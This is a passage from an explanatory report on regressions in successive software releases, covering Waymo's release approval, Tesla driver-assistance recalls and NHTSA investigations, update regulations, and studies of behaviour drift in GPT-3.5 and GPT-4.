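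Some researchers have looked at trends across releases instead. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability growth models to disengagements, in which a human driver takes over, from 51 months of Waymo's public road tests, a period with many software updates. They concluded that the models could help with planning tests. Their 2020 paper argues against using such trends to decide whether a car is safe. A trend can be downward on average even when individual releases make things worse, and a company has to approve each release individually.

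Knowing that a new version is "no worse" is also of limited use for an error catalogue, because the phrase refers to the total failure rate. In the 100-item example from the first section, the new version was clearly no worse, but 6 of its 15 errors were new. An assessor could be certain that an update was an improvement, and carry over every mile driven before it, without knowing which of the catalogue's entries still hold.

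### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo combines old and new evidence by judgement. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's twelve criteria for approving a release, including cybersecurity, predicted collisions and compliance with traffic rules. Favarò and colleagues all worked for Waymo and published neither the targets for the criteria nor any release's results, so outsiders can assess the method but not how well it works. Waymo (2025) also acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that a release is ready.

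Waymo first tests each release in simulation, using situations where another road user creates a sudden danger. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the method, which the company used before starting its driverless services in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo compares the release with a model of an unimpaired human driver who keeps their eyes on the conflict. It scores the release on whether it avoids more collisions than the model and whether the remaining ones are less severe.

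Waymo sets a minimum score for each group of scenarios. Like overall accuracy, such a score can hide regressions when improvements offset them. The published criteria don't require a release to pass every scenario its predecessor passed, but they do require Waymo to check predicted collision performance for regressions against earlier releases. Reviewers also receive a report that tracks other measures across releases. A single event can block a deployment, and this has happened.

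Replay starts from recorded driving. By 2015, Google's developers could already use the basic idea to work out whether a car would have crashed if its test driver had not taken over from the software. Waymo now combines actual collisions with simulated versions of collisions and near misses from testing and earlier operation. It uses these to predict the new release's collisions per million miles, by severity, and compares the predictions with a human benchmark.

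Developers can use replay as a regression test by running a new release through situations that an earlier one encountered and checking whether it handles them as well. The collection of recordings grows with every mile, and it can include drives that went well, which a list of old errors leaves out. But the recorded road users can't react to the new release. If it brakes earlier than the old one did, a recorded car behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. If it approaches a junction more slowly, a van that once pulled out dangerously close may now do so far ahead, and the release passes without facing the original danger. Developers can replace the recorded road users with simulated ones that react, but the result then depends on how realistically they behave.

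By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. Ten billion miles is about 36 times the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but simulated miles are only as trustworthy as the simulation. They are most useful for errors that developers already know how to simulate.

The criteria also cover known errors. Waymo assesses bugs found on the road and in simulation by their root cause, novelty and the worst harm they could plausibly cause. It tracks any risk still above "very low" and sets a deadline for resolving it. This comes close to an internal error catalogue that the company reviews at each approval.

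Favarò and colleagues also allow data from earlier releases that remain "behaviorally relevant". They acknowledge that the balance between old and new data depends on how much the software has changed, and that different kinds of data justify different degrees of confidence. But they give no formula for deciding when an old release still counts. Reviewers make an overall judgement, whereas Littlewood and colleagues would ask for a number. That is understandable, since nobody has a reliable way to measure c for a retrained driving system, but it makes it hard to see how much of an approval depends on miles driven on earlier releases.

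The last part is staged deployment. A group of senior managers reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can limit the conditions in which the release drives, the total mileage of the fleet and the share of it in each city. The release then reaches the cars gradually, while staff check whether it performs as predicted. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) had already described monitoring after deployment as a check on the approval.

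Installing a release on a few cars first limits the damage from an error more than it speeds up the error's discovery. Suppose a release contains an error that occurs once per million miles, and the company installs it on 100 of 2,000 cars. These drive about 100,000 miles a week, so the error has about a 10% chance of appearing in the first week, compared with 86% if the whole fleet had the release. On average, the error first appears after a million miles in either case, but the smaller group repeats it less often afterwards. If the company needs a week to understand the problem and return to the earlier release, the whole fleet would repeat the error about twice in that time, while the 100 cars would most likely not repeat it.

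The first stage is unlikely to reveal rarer errors. An error that occurs once per 100 million miles has only a 3% chance of appearing in the first three million. Recent research tries to tie the size of each stage to evidence from the previous one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this as "confidence bootstrapping", in which early deployment keeps exposure small and safe driving gradually justifies stronger predictions about a limited period ahead.

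### Which release was driving

Outsiders can follow changes between releases only if they know which release was driving. NHTSA's opening document for the school bus investigation identifies the system as Waymo's "5th Generation" and gives no release number. Favarò and colleagues define an approved configuration by both its hardware and its software, so a generation name alone does not identify the software release.

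Published totals also combine many software releases, so they can show how safe a company's driving has been overall but may not describe the current release. According to the NHTSA document, Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. Even at two million miles a week, that distance would take almost a year. Kalra and Paddock cited 1.3 million miles and 11 crashes for Google's test cars over six years of software development, from 2009 to 2015.

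Suppose ten releases each drive 10 million miles. The first nine have 10 crashes each, and the tenth, which is now on the road, has 30. The combined rate is 1.2 crashes per million miles, but the tenth release has a rate of 3. To detect the change, an outside researcher would need the release number for every crash and the miles driven on each release.

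## 2021–2026: Driver-assistance updates that made driving worse, and the rules for updates

US recall reports often include the release number, which is missing from NHTSA's opening document on Waymo. In a recall, a manufacturer formally reports a safety defect and its remedy to the regulator. When the remedy is only new software, the report can list both the release with the defect and the release that corrects it.

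Some of the most detailed cases come from Tesla, a US carmaker that sends its cars frequent over-the-air updates (new software delivered wirelessly). Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is driver-assistance software, which steers and brakes but must be supervised by a human driver. In October 2020 Tesla began giving a test version, FSD Beta, to a limited group of owners.

### FSD Beta 10.3

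Tesla planned to release version 10.3 of FSD Beta on Friday, 22 October 2021. On Saturday its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that internal testers had found a regression in some left turns at traffic lights. He expected to release the version on Sunday, after a fix (Teixeira and Jin, Reuters). It went out late on Saturday, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). Up to this point the testing had worked, since it found the left-turn regression before any customer had the software.

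On Sunday morning, owners began to report collision warnings when nothing was in the way, and some cars braked for no reason. The Drive's *Tesla Pulls FSD Beta Update, Issues Quick Fix After Harsh Driver Feedback* also collected complaints about steering and cruise control. In one reported incident, a Tesla braked hard, tried to steer around an object that wasn't there and almost hit another car. Its driver said the new version had arrived overnight and that Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, was not engaged.

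Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On cars that had, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned the software to an earlier release (a rollback), or did both. Musk announced a temporary return to version 10.2. By Sunday evening, engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had written a fix, which they tested through the night. Tesla began sending it out on Monday morning and decided on Tuesday to file a recall.

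Tesla's amended December report listed 11,728 recalled cars, slightly more than the 11,704 that Claims Journal (2021) gave in early November. Tesla had received 39 customer reports that were or might have been related, and knew of no crashes or injuries. By 12 November every affected car had the correction or a later release.

The fault began when a car left one of two standby modes, in which one of its two computer chips is in a low-power state. The new release broke the communication between the chips at that moment, so the neural networks that process video on one of them ran less regularly than intended. Their output could then give another vehicle a negative speed, as if it were moving backwards, and the car warned the driver or braked to avoid a collision that was not going to happen.

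This regression differs from the ones in the retraining experiments, where new weights produced new errors. A network can also make new errors with its weights unchanged if the software around it delivers data at the wrong time. The fault also affected emergency braking, which was not the function Tesla was updating. Emergency braking is active whether or not the driver is using FSD, so a regression suite made up only of FSD drives could have missed the fault.

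In the rollback, some cars temporarily lost emergency braking, and some owners lost FSD Beta altogether. The false warnings also lowered some drivers' safety scores, which Tesla used to set prices for its own car insurance. The Drive reported that the corrected release did not appear to restore the scores.

### What internal testing could have caught

Musk responded to the complaints by saying that such problems were to be expected in beta software, because internal testing cannot cover all hardware configurations in all conditions. He is right about the arithmetic, since ten settings with two states each already give 1,024 combinations, before counting differences in road and weather.

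But a test suite could have caught this fault without covering every combination, by including a car that woke from standby and then met other vehicles. Parked cars ordinarily wake from standby, and Tesla reproduced the fault within a day once it knew where to look. The right test looks obvious in hindsight, but a developer has many such transitions to think of.

Customers sent 39 reports from 11,728 cars in two days, or about one for every 300 cars. If an internal fleet of 100 cars had produced reports at that rate, Tesla would have had about a 28% chance of receiving at least one; with 1,000 cars, the chance would have been about 96%. The true rate of the fault was probably higher, since not every owner who saw a false warning would have reported it. Professional testers would also have been more alert than owners.

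These figures give some support to Musk's argument that a small internal fleet couldn't be expected to find every fault. But that argument doesn't justify sending the release to nearly 12,000 cars in one night. Sending it to 1,000 cars first would very likely have revealed the fault before the other ten thousand or so received it. Unlike the owners, the driver of the car that was almost hit had not agreed to take part in a test of unfinished software.

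### An intended function that became a recall

Three months later Tesla recalled 53,822 cars for something that its engineers had built on purpose. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a "rolling stop" function, which let a car pass through a junction where every approach has a stop sign without coming to a complete stop. The function had arrived with a release of 20 October 2020. It worked only under the following conditions:

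- The driver had enabled it in the settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function and decided on 20 January to disable it, beginning with a release due in early February. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries that the function had caused.

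US traffic law requires a full stop at a stop sign, so the cars were making an error. A regression suite would have missed it, because a suite checks software against what its developers want, and these developers wanted the car to roll. The error was also much easier to fix than a fault in a learned model, because Tesla knew exactly when the behaviour occurred and could turn it off.

The problems behind the two recalls therefore require different checks before a release. Rerunning old tests can find a broken emergency brake if the tests include the right situation, but to find an unlawful design, someone has to compare the intended behaviour with the law. Here, that comparison seems to have happened only after the function had been on the road for 15 months.

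### Unexpected braking and the limits of complaints

Tesla corrected version 10.3 in two days, but NHTSA spent more than four years on a different kind of unexpected braking. In February 2022 the agency opened an investigation into about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Owners reported that the cars suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 mph on fast roads with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The slowdowns involved the driver-assistance features, not the emergency braking system.

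NHTSA's *PE22002 Close Resume* (2026) reports that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data matched the company's move in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This suggests that the change made the cars worse in one respect, but the sensors changed along with the software, so it is not a clean comparison of two releases. Tesla released updates to address the problem in February and March 2022. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA had identified no collisions and closed the investigation in June 2026 without requiring any action, but said that this did not rule out a defect.

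Complaints are hard to use as a measure of how often the braking occurred. NHTSA held 1,182 reports, while Tesla's records contained 25,731, about 22 times as many. Complaints to the agency also coincided with publicity, including the recall of version 10.3 and the opening of the investigation, so part of the early increase may reflect owners learning where to complain. The later decline fits with a successful repair, but owners may also have become used to the braking or stopped bothering to report it. Complaints can alert a regulator to a new error, but calculating its rate for an error catalogue also requires the number of miles driven and the share of events that owners reported.

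### Did the Autopilot recall work?

A release can also fail to fix the error it was meant to fix. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars with Autopilot, which combines cruise control with automatic steering. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. According to NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume*, the agency's analysis indicated that Autopilot's controls and warnings were in certain circumstances insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

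The remedy was another over-the-air update, and it was meant to change how drivers behave. It had five parts:

- an option to switch on Autopilot with one pull of the control stalk
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings
- larger and higher warning text on the screens of two models

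On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened a new one into whether the recall had worked (*RQ24009 Open Resume*, 2024). It had counted 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In a letter to Tesla (*Information Request ID RQ24009*, 2024), NHTSA sorted these crashes into the three types from the earlier investigation. In nine, the car struck something in its path. In six, the car lost grip. In the other five, the driver had unintentionally cancelled the automatic steering by moving the wheel, but cruise control had stayed on.

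These 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate any of the three types, but without mileage figures they don't show whether it made them rarer. At its test centre, with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found no difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began. The one-pull option was off by default in cars that received the update, and drivers could turn it on or off, even while driving. With the option on, moving the wheel cancels both automatic steering and cruise control, and the car slows noticeably. The confusion behind the five crashes remains possible when the option is off.

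Tesla also kept changing the software after the recall. It altered the sensitivity of the attention checks that follow activation, which were part of the remedy. It also released one update to reduce crashes on wet roads and another to reduce high-speed collisions in lanes that force a turn, and NHTSA wanted to know why neither was included in the recall. Drivers are safer when a manufacturer removes a dangerous error in a routine update, but an outsider who keeps a record of the errors may not learn that this one has been fixed.

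The letter asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot in use, separately for cars with and without the remedy, and for each car's software and hardware versions. NHTSA could use these figures to calculate crash rates before and after the update, although the drivers who installed it first may have differed from the rest.

NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. In August 2024 the agency gave Tesla more time for part of its reply (NHTSA, 2024). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, as remedied by January 2026, but this figure measures only how many cars installed the update.

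NHTSA has accepted updates as a fix in another case. In April 2026 it closed an investigation into Tesla's Smart Summon, which lets an owner move a parked car by phone. NHTSA's *PE24033 Close Resume* counts 97 crashes. Tesla had released several updates to improve detection of obstacles and blocked cameras. According to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*, the agency cited these updates and the low frequency and severity of the incidents, none of which had injured anyone.

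The agency has been more cautious about FSD in poor visibility. In March 2026 it moved an investigation of about 3.2 million vehicles to a more advanced stage. Tesla had updated the software that detects when a camera's view is poor. NHTSA's *EA26002 Open Resume* (2026) sets out plans to examine six recent incidents that may be related, as well as which cars have the new version, how well it detects the problem and how it warns the driver.

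### Reported regressions in 2025 and 2026

No regulator has reported on most of Tesla's recent releases, so the evidence comes from owners, trade sites and enthusiasts. FSD version 14, the first major update in a year, began to reach customers in late 2025. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* described new errors, including repeated jabs at the brakes. It also reported that the distance between disengagements had grown, though less than expected. That growth would fit the pattern from the retraining experiments.

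Reports about later versions are more specific and harder to confirm. After version 14.3.1, an owner posted a video in which the car swung too wide on a left turn across oncoming traffic, and some others described the same behaviour. Tesla Oracle's *FSD v14.3.1 (2026.2.9.7)* also described another tester's video, in which the same version made a difficult left turn in Florida precisely. Both videos can be accurate. If a release mishandles a certain turn one time in ten, a tester who films ten attempts still has a 35% chance of seeing no errors. One bad turn also doesn't prove a regression, because the previous version may have failed about as often without anyone filming it.

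Several reports concern cars with Tesla's older computer, Hardware 3. TeslaMagz's *Tesla puts 2026.8.6 on hold due to HW3 bugs* reported that Tesla had slowed the rollout of one release after owners described cars drifting within their lane on straight roads. In August 2026, the OECD's incident monitor recorded overheating and failed computers after Tesla gave these cars a reduced version of FSD 14. The entry, *Tesla FSD v14 Lite Update Causes Overheating and Hardware Failures* (2026), has an AI-generated summary of other reports, so it is weak evidence for how many cars were affected or why.

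If these accounts are right, they support part of Musk's argument from 2021, since a release may work on one computer and fail on another. But Tesla knows which computers it has put in its cars, and testing each release on every supported computer is a far smaller task than testing it in all conditions. Each entry in an error catalogue should name the hardware as well as the release number.

An update may even install an older version of the driving software. In July 2026, one apparently moved some cars from FSD 14.3.4 back to 14.2.2.5. *Tesla Update 2026.20.200.1* (2026), a post by the accessories seller Basenor, quotes a tracking service that believed Tesla had sent out a factory version by mistake. The affected cars would have had a newer update number but an older driving system, and any errors Tesla had fixed between the two versions could have returned.

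Owners' published reports are not a random sample, because owners choose where to drive, when to take over and which clips to post, and enthusiasts may install new versions earlier than others. The reports are most useful for finding situations to test. For example, a developer who sees a video of a bad left turn can test that turn repeatedly on the old and new versions, which could establish whether the new one is worse.

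### How drivers adjust to an update

There is little direct evidence on how drivers adjust to updates. The workers in Bansal and colleagues' game needed time to learn an update's new errors, even though they saw the result of every decision immediately, which is much more feedback than a driver gets.

Suppose owners drive 1,000 miles a month with driver assistance, and a new release has an error that occurs once per 1,000 miles on average. By the reasoning behind Kalra and Paddock's mileage formula, 37% of these owners will not encounter the error in the first month. If the next release arrives then, those 37% will have had no chance to learn about the error from experience. They can read release notes, but a manufacturer can describe only the regressions it knows about.

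Drivers may also keep habits they formed under an earlier release. In the unexpected-braking complaints, drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown, which was a sensible response to a false alarm. If a later release brakes mostly for real obstacles, a driver who still presses the accelerator by reflex may make matters worse. No collision in NHTSA's investigation happened this way, and it is unknown how long such habits last after an update. Because of this risk, drivers probably need to hear about repaired errors as well as new ones.

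After the Autopilot recall, the same movement of the steering wheel has different effects depending on a setting. A driver who borrows a car, or forgets having changed the setting, can be wrong about what the system will do even if the release has not changed.

### What the rules require before and after a release

Under US law, most of the checking happens after the release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no regulator has to approve a driver-assistance update before it goes out. Once a company decides that a safety defect exists, it must report the defect within five working days. Waymo's recalls follow the same procedure.

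A carmaker may file a recall months after it releases the repair. On 3 June 2025, the US carmaker Rivian released an update that fixed an error in which its highway assistance failed to identify the vehicle ahead. It filed the recall, for 24,214 vehicles, on 8 September, according to the acknowledgement by NHTSA (2025). Owners with the latest software already had the repair by then, so a researcher who used the recall to date the error would place it too late. Nothing in the recall suggests that an earlier release identified the vehicle correctly, so the error may not have been a regression.

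In Europe and many other markets, authorities approve a type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it, and an update can undermine that approval. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, therefore requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, a manufacturer must identify the target vehicles, confirm that the update is compatible with their configuration, and assess whether it affects any approved system or any other system needed for safe driving. It must also check how the updated system depends on others. This check is aimed at faults like the one in FSD version 10.3, which disrupted emergency braking.

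The regulation also provides for a software identification number, the RXSWIN, where "RX" stands for the UN regulation that covers the system. An inspector can read the number through a standard connection in the car and compare it with the manufacturer's records. But the manufacturer has to change it only when an update requires a new or extended approval. Two releases with different errors can share a number, so an error catalogue still needs the release number. If an update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The regulation does not require an automatic return if the update installs correctly but the car then drives badly.

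Regulation 156 requires suitable processes for testing software, and the approval authority audits them. The regulation does not set driving situations on which every release must be tested, or limit how many situations a release may fail that the previous release passed. A company could meet the requirement with a thorough regression suite or with a much less thorough one that the authority accepts.

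China requires carmakers to have more contact with the government before releasing an update. A February 2025 notice from its industry ministry and market regulator requires them to test updates adequately and file them with the authorities before sending them out. If an update changes a vehicle's approved technical characteristics, the carmaker must amend the approval first. Under rules from 2021, carmakers may not add or update automated driving functions over the air without permission. The authorities also forbid carmakers to use updates to conceal defects, and a repair that amounts to a recall needs its own filing. A mandatory technical standard on vehicle software updates, similar in approach to the UN regulation, took effect in January 2026. These rules give officials a record of changes and a chance to intervene, but they too leave the choice of regression tests largely to the manufacturer.

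The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for more specific evidence from makers of medical devices that contain AI. A significant change to such a device normally needs a new application. Since 2022, the law has let a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application, and changes that follow the approved plan do not need a new one. The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends that the plan include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

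The protocol sets the test methods and minimum results before the company knows how the new version performs, which makes it harder to choose a favourable test afterwards. The assessment compares the device with and without each change and covers the combined effects of several changes. A change that is outside the plan or misses its targets cannot use this shortcut. Of the four sets of rules, this one comes closest to requiring regression evidence before release. It suits planned, limited changes, such as retraining on images from a new scanner, better than a rewrite of a whole driving system.

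Even here, the required results can be totals, which can hide regressions just as Waymo's minimum scores can. To prevent this, the plan would have to limit negative flips as well as total errors.

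## 2023–2024: Measuring behaviour drift in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

A medical device maker has both versions of its device, so the FDA can ask for a comparison before release. A company whose product gets answers from another company's language model through an API (application programming interface, a connection between programs) is in a weaker position, because the provider decides when to replace the model.

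By mid-2023 users could reach GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a general name, such as gpt-3.5-turbo, which led to whichever version OpenAI currently preferred. They could also choose a snapshot, a dated version that OpenAI promised to leave unchanged for as long as it offered it. Many users felt that GPT-4 had become worse since its release, and some suspected OpenAI of weakening it to save money, which OpenAI denied. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known attempt to measure behaviour drift, a change over time in how a model offered under one name responds to the same inputs.

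### The March and June versions

The three researchers, from Stanford and Berkeley, sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 snapshots of both models. Their first draft covered four tasks, and the table gives the results for three of them.

| Task and measure | GPT-4, March (%) | GPT-4, June (%) | GPT-3.5, March (%) | GPT-3.5, June (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 prime numbers, correct answers | 97.6 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 86.8 |
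| 100 sensitive questions, direct answers | 21 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 50 easy programming problems, code that passed as delivered | 52 | 10 | 22 | 2 |

Both models improved by about two points on the fourth task, a set of visual puzzles, but in June GPT-4 failed some puzzles it had solved in March.

Even the first draft reported mixed results. GPT-4 answered 5% of the sensitive questions, down from 21%, which was an improvement because the models were not supposed to answer them. It also became better at resisting a popular trick for getting around its safety training. Zou told Scientific American that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. Most of the attention still went to the prime number results. An OpenAI employee replied that the team knew of the reported regressions and was looking into them, according to CIO Dive.

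### A test with only one right answer

Narayanan and Kapoor, of Princeton University, objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the draft showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. A language model acquires its abilities in pre-training, which takes months for the largest models and which developers do not repeat. They do regularly repeat fine-tuning, a cheaper stage that shapes how the model responds to a particular prompt and can bring out or suppress an ability. A model may therefore stop doing something it could still do if the user asked differently.

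They also noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. Take a model that cannot recognise primes at all and simply answers "prime" for a share q of the numbers, whatever they are. On a test made up of primes, its accuracy is q. On a test of composite numbers (those with smaller divisors), it is 1 − q. On an equal mixture, it is

(q + (1 − q)) / 2 = 50%

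for any value of q. If an update changed such a model's habit from q = 97.6% to q = 2.4%, its score on the primes would fall exactly as GPT-4's did, while its score on the mixture would stay at 50%. The update would have changed only which answer the model gives by default.

Narayanan and Kapoor tested all four versions on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at identifying primes.

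### What the revised version changed

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test. On this larger test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called 987 of the 1,000 numbers composite, so it got nearly all the composites right but only 12 of the primes. It would have scored 50% by calling every number composite.

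The March figure of 84% is harder to reconcile with pure guessing. If that version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. The two teams chose their composites differently, which probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any with a factor below 30, so that none would be easy to recognise as composite. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are divisible by 2 or 5, as their last digit shows. A model that spotted the easy cases and guessed "prime" for the rest would do well on Chen and colleagues' test but fail Narayanan and Kapoor's.

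Both teams found that the June version of GPT-4 no longer wrote out its reasoning, even though the prompt asked it to think step by step. Its average response fell from 638 characters in March to about four in June, which is only enough for the answer. Asking for steps raised its score by 24 points in March, from 59.6%, but added almost nothing to its June score of 51.0%.

The teams disagreed about whether the steps in the March version's answers showed real checking. For the number 19,997, the model listed the primes it needed to check, from 3 to 139, and then wrote that none of them divided it. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the model only appeared to check the number without doing so. Chen and colleagues printed the same response as correct reasoning and reported that a second attempt had gone through the divisors one by one. The example can't settle the disagreement because 19,997 is prime,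 so a guess of "prime" and a full check give the same answer.

A second mathematical task in the revised version is better evidence. An integer is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, which gives 1 + 0 = 1. The model had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. When asked to show its steps, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that request, its accuracy rose from 27.0% to 32.0%. No default answer could have produced 83.6%, so the March version's steps did help here.

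This fits the claim that GPT-4 had changed its behaviour but kept its ability. In a later summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) wrote that users needed slightly different prompts to bring it out. But their essay reports no test of such a prompt, so it remained unproven that rewording would have restored the March results.

### When a formatting change counts as an error

The programming result depended on formatting. The prompt asked for code only, but in June both models began to put marks around the code that tell a chat window to display it as code. The website that judged the solutions tried to run the whole response, including the marks, and rejected it. Chen and colleagues at first counted these answers as failures without checking the code inside. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that this penalized the model for formatting meant to be helpful.

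In the revised version, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and submitted the code again. On this test, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, and GPT-3.5's rose from 46% to 48%. The June version of GPT-4 wrote better code but had stopped following the formatting instruction.

Several of the study's largest changes involved the format of answers. In March, GPT-4 correctly followed 99.5% of instructions to answer yes or no in square brackets, but in June it followed only 0.5%. In the example Chen and colleagues give, the June version used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer. In another test, GPT-4 answered questions through a software package that expected responses in a fixed format. It scored 1.2% in March, partly because the package could not read its answers, and 37.8% in June.

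The effect of such a change depends on how the answer is used. A person reading the code in a chat window would have been better off with the June version than the March one, but a program that ran the code automatically would have failed on 45 of 50 problems in June, up from 24 in March.

### What survives the objection

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of ability. People spend time finding prompts that work for them, and those prompts may stop working after an update. Willison (2023), a software developer, doubted that GPT-4 had declined, but asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation.

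A list of GPT-4's errors compiled in March would have been out of date by June. The March version made 12 errors on the 500 primes in the paper's first draft, and the June version made 488. At least 476 of the June errors were on numbers that the March version had got right. A user who had learned in March to double-check the answer "prime" needed to double-check the answer "composite" by June.

The results on a medical licensing exam, reported in the revised version, are less extreme than those on the prime test. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. These figures imply that between 4.2% and 8.2% of all its answers went from right to wrong, or roughly 5% to 9% of the questions it had answered correctly in March. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, but 27.9% of its answers changed.

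Some of these changes would have occurred without any update, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Chen and colleagues checked this with an opinion survey. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June, but only 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version. They also cite ChatLog, a project that recorded ChatGPT's responses over time and found mostly shifts of less than 5% on common tests. The large changes come from particular tasks and prompts, so they are a poor guide to how much GPT-4 changed overall.

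### Where the regressions were

In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) studied which answers change when a provider updates the model behind its API, using the common task of deciding whether an online comment is toxic. They compared five GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI released between March 2022 and September 2023, treating each of the ten possible pairs as an update. They tested four prompts on 1,000 comments from a general website and 174 discussions from GitHub, a platform where programmers share code.

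Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the 80 combinations of update, prompt and dataset, usually by more than five points. Across all combinations, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. At least one correct prediction was lost in 87.9% of the combinations where accuracy improved, though one is a low threshold in a set of 1,000.

One update changed accuracy in opposite directions on the two datasets. The table gives the average accuracy over the four prompts and the score of a program that labels every comment non-toxic.

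| | General comments (%) | GitHub discussions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 76.8 | 82.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 88.7 | 65.7 |
| Always "non-toxic" | 95.9 | 57.5 |

Ma and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's new training method caused the difference. The scores would also fit a model that had become more likely to answer "non-toxic". That tendency would raise the score on the general comments, of which only 41 of 1,000 were toxic, and lower it on the GitHub discussions, of which 74 of 174 were toxic. The prime number test had a more severe form of the same problem.

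The regressions were also concentrated in toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the GitHub data but accounted for 90% of its regressions. Regressions were especially common where the toxicity was severe, concerned politics or targeted someone's code. For a moderator using these models, most of the new errors would have been abusive posts getting through.

Developers might hope to find regressions by looking at borderline cases. To test this, Ma and colleagues ran each model 20 times on the same comment with some randomness switched on and calculated the entropy of its answers:

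E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the runs that gave answer i. Entropy is highest when the answers are evenly split and zero when all 20 agree. Comments whose answers flipped had higher entropy on average, but in 63.8% of regressions it was zero. Twenty identical answers do not prove complete certainty, since a model that gives the other answer 5% of the time would still produce them in about a third of cases. But a regression suite made up of comments on which the model wavered would have missed most of the regressions. As with the image classifiers, uncertainty was only a partial guide to where the next version would fail.

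### Three changes to regression testing

In ordinary regression testing, developers expect a program to keep passing the tests it has passed before, and they treat a single failure as a bug. When about one prediction in nine regresses, there are too many failures for a developer to investigate each one. Ma and colleagues proposed three changes.

A first proposal is to test slices of the data, meaning groups of similar cases, instead of single items. A test fails only when accuracy on a slice drops by more than a set amount. Suppose an updated toxicity filter misclassifies 15 more of the 74 toxic GitHub discussions but correctly classifies 15 more of the 100 harmless ones. Total accuracy stays the same, but accuracy on the toxic slice falls by about 20 points, and the test fails.

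Testing by slice suits an error catalogue, which is also organised by kind of situation, but someone has to define the slices in advance. Ma and colleagues could do so only because earlier researchers had labelled the GitHub discussions by type. Accuracy on small slices is also unreliable, because a single changed answer in a slice of 25 items moves it by four percentage points.

Their second proposal was to record prompts together with model versions. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on the general comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two worked examples. Customers who used the general name received this update without choosing it. A prompt a developer rejected under one version may be the best choice under the next, so old prompts are worth keeping and retesting. A catalogue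 entry therefore describes a model and a prompt together.

Finally, tests have to allow for random variation, since a model can fail a test once and pass it on the next attempt. Ma and colleagues left open how many times each test should be repeated, and later researchers developed better ways to separate real change from noise.

### Snapshots and forced retirement

A customer can avoid sudden changes by using a snapshot, but only until the provider withdraws it. In 2023 OpenAI kept snapshots available for a few months. Four of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested already had retirement dates in 2024.

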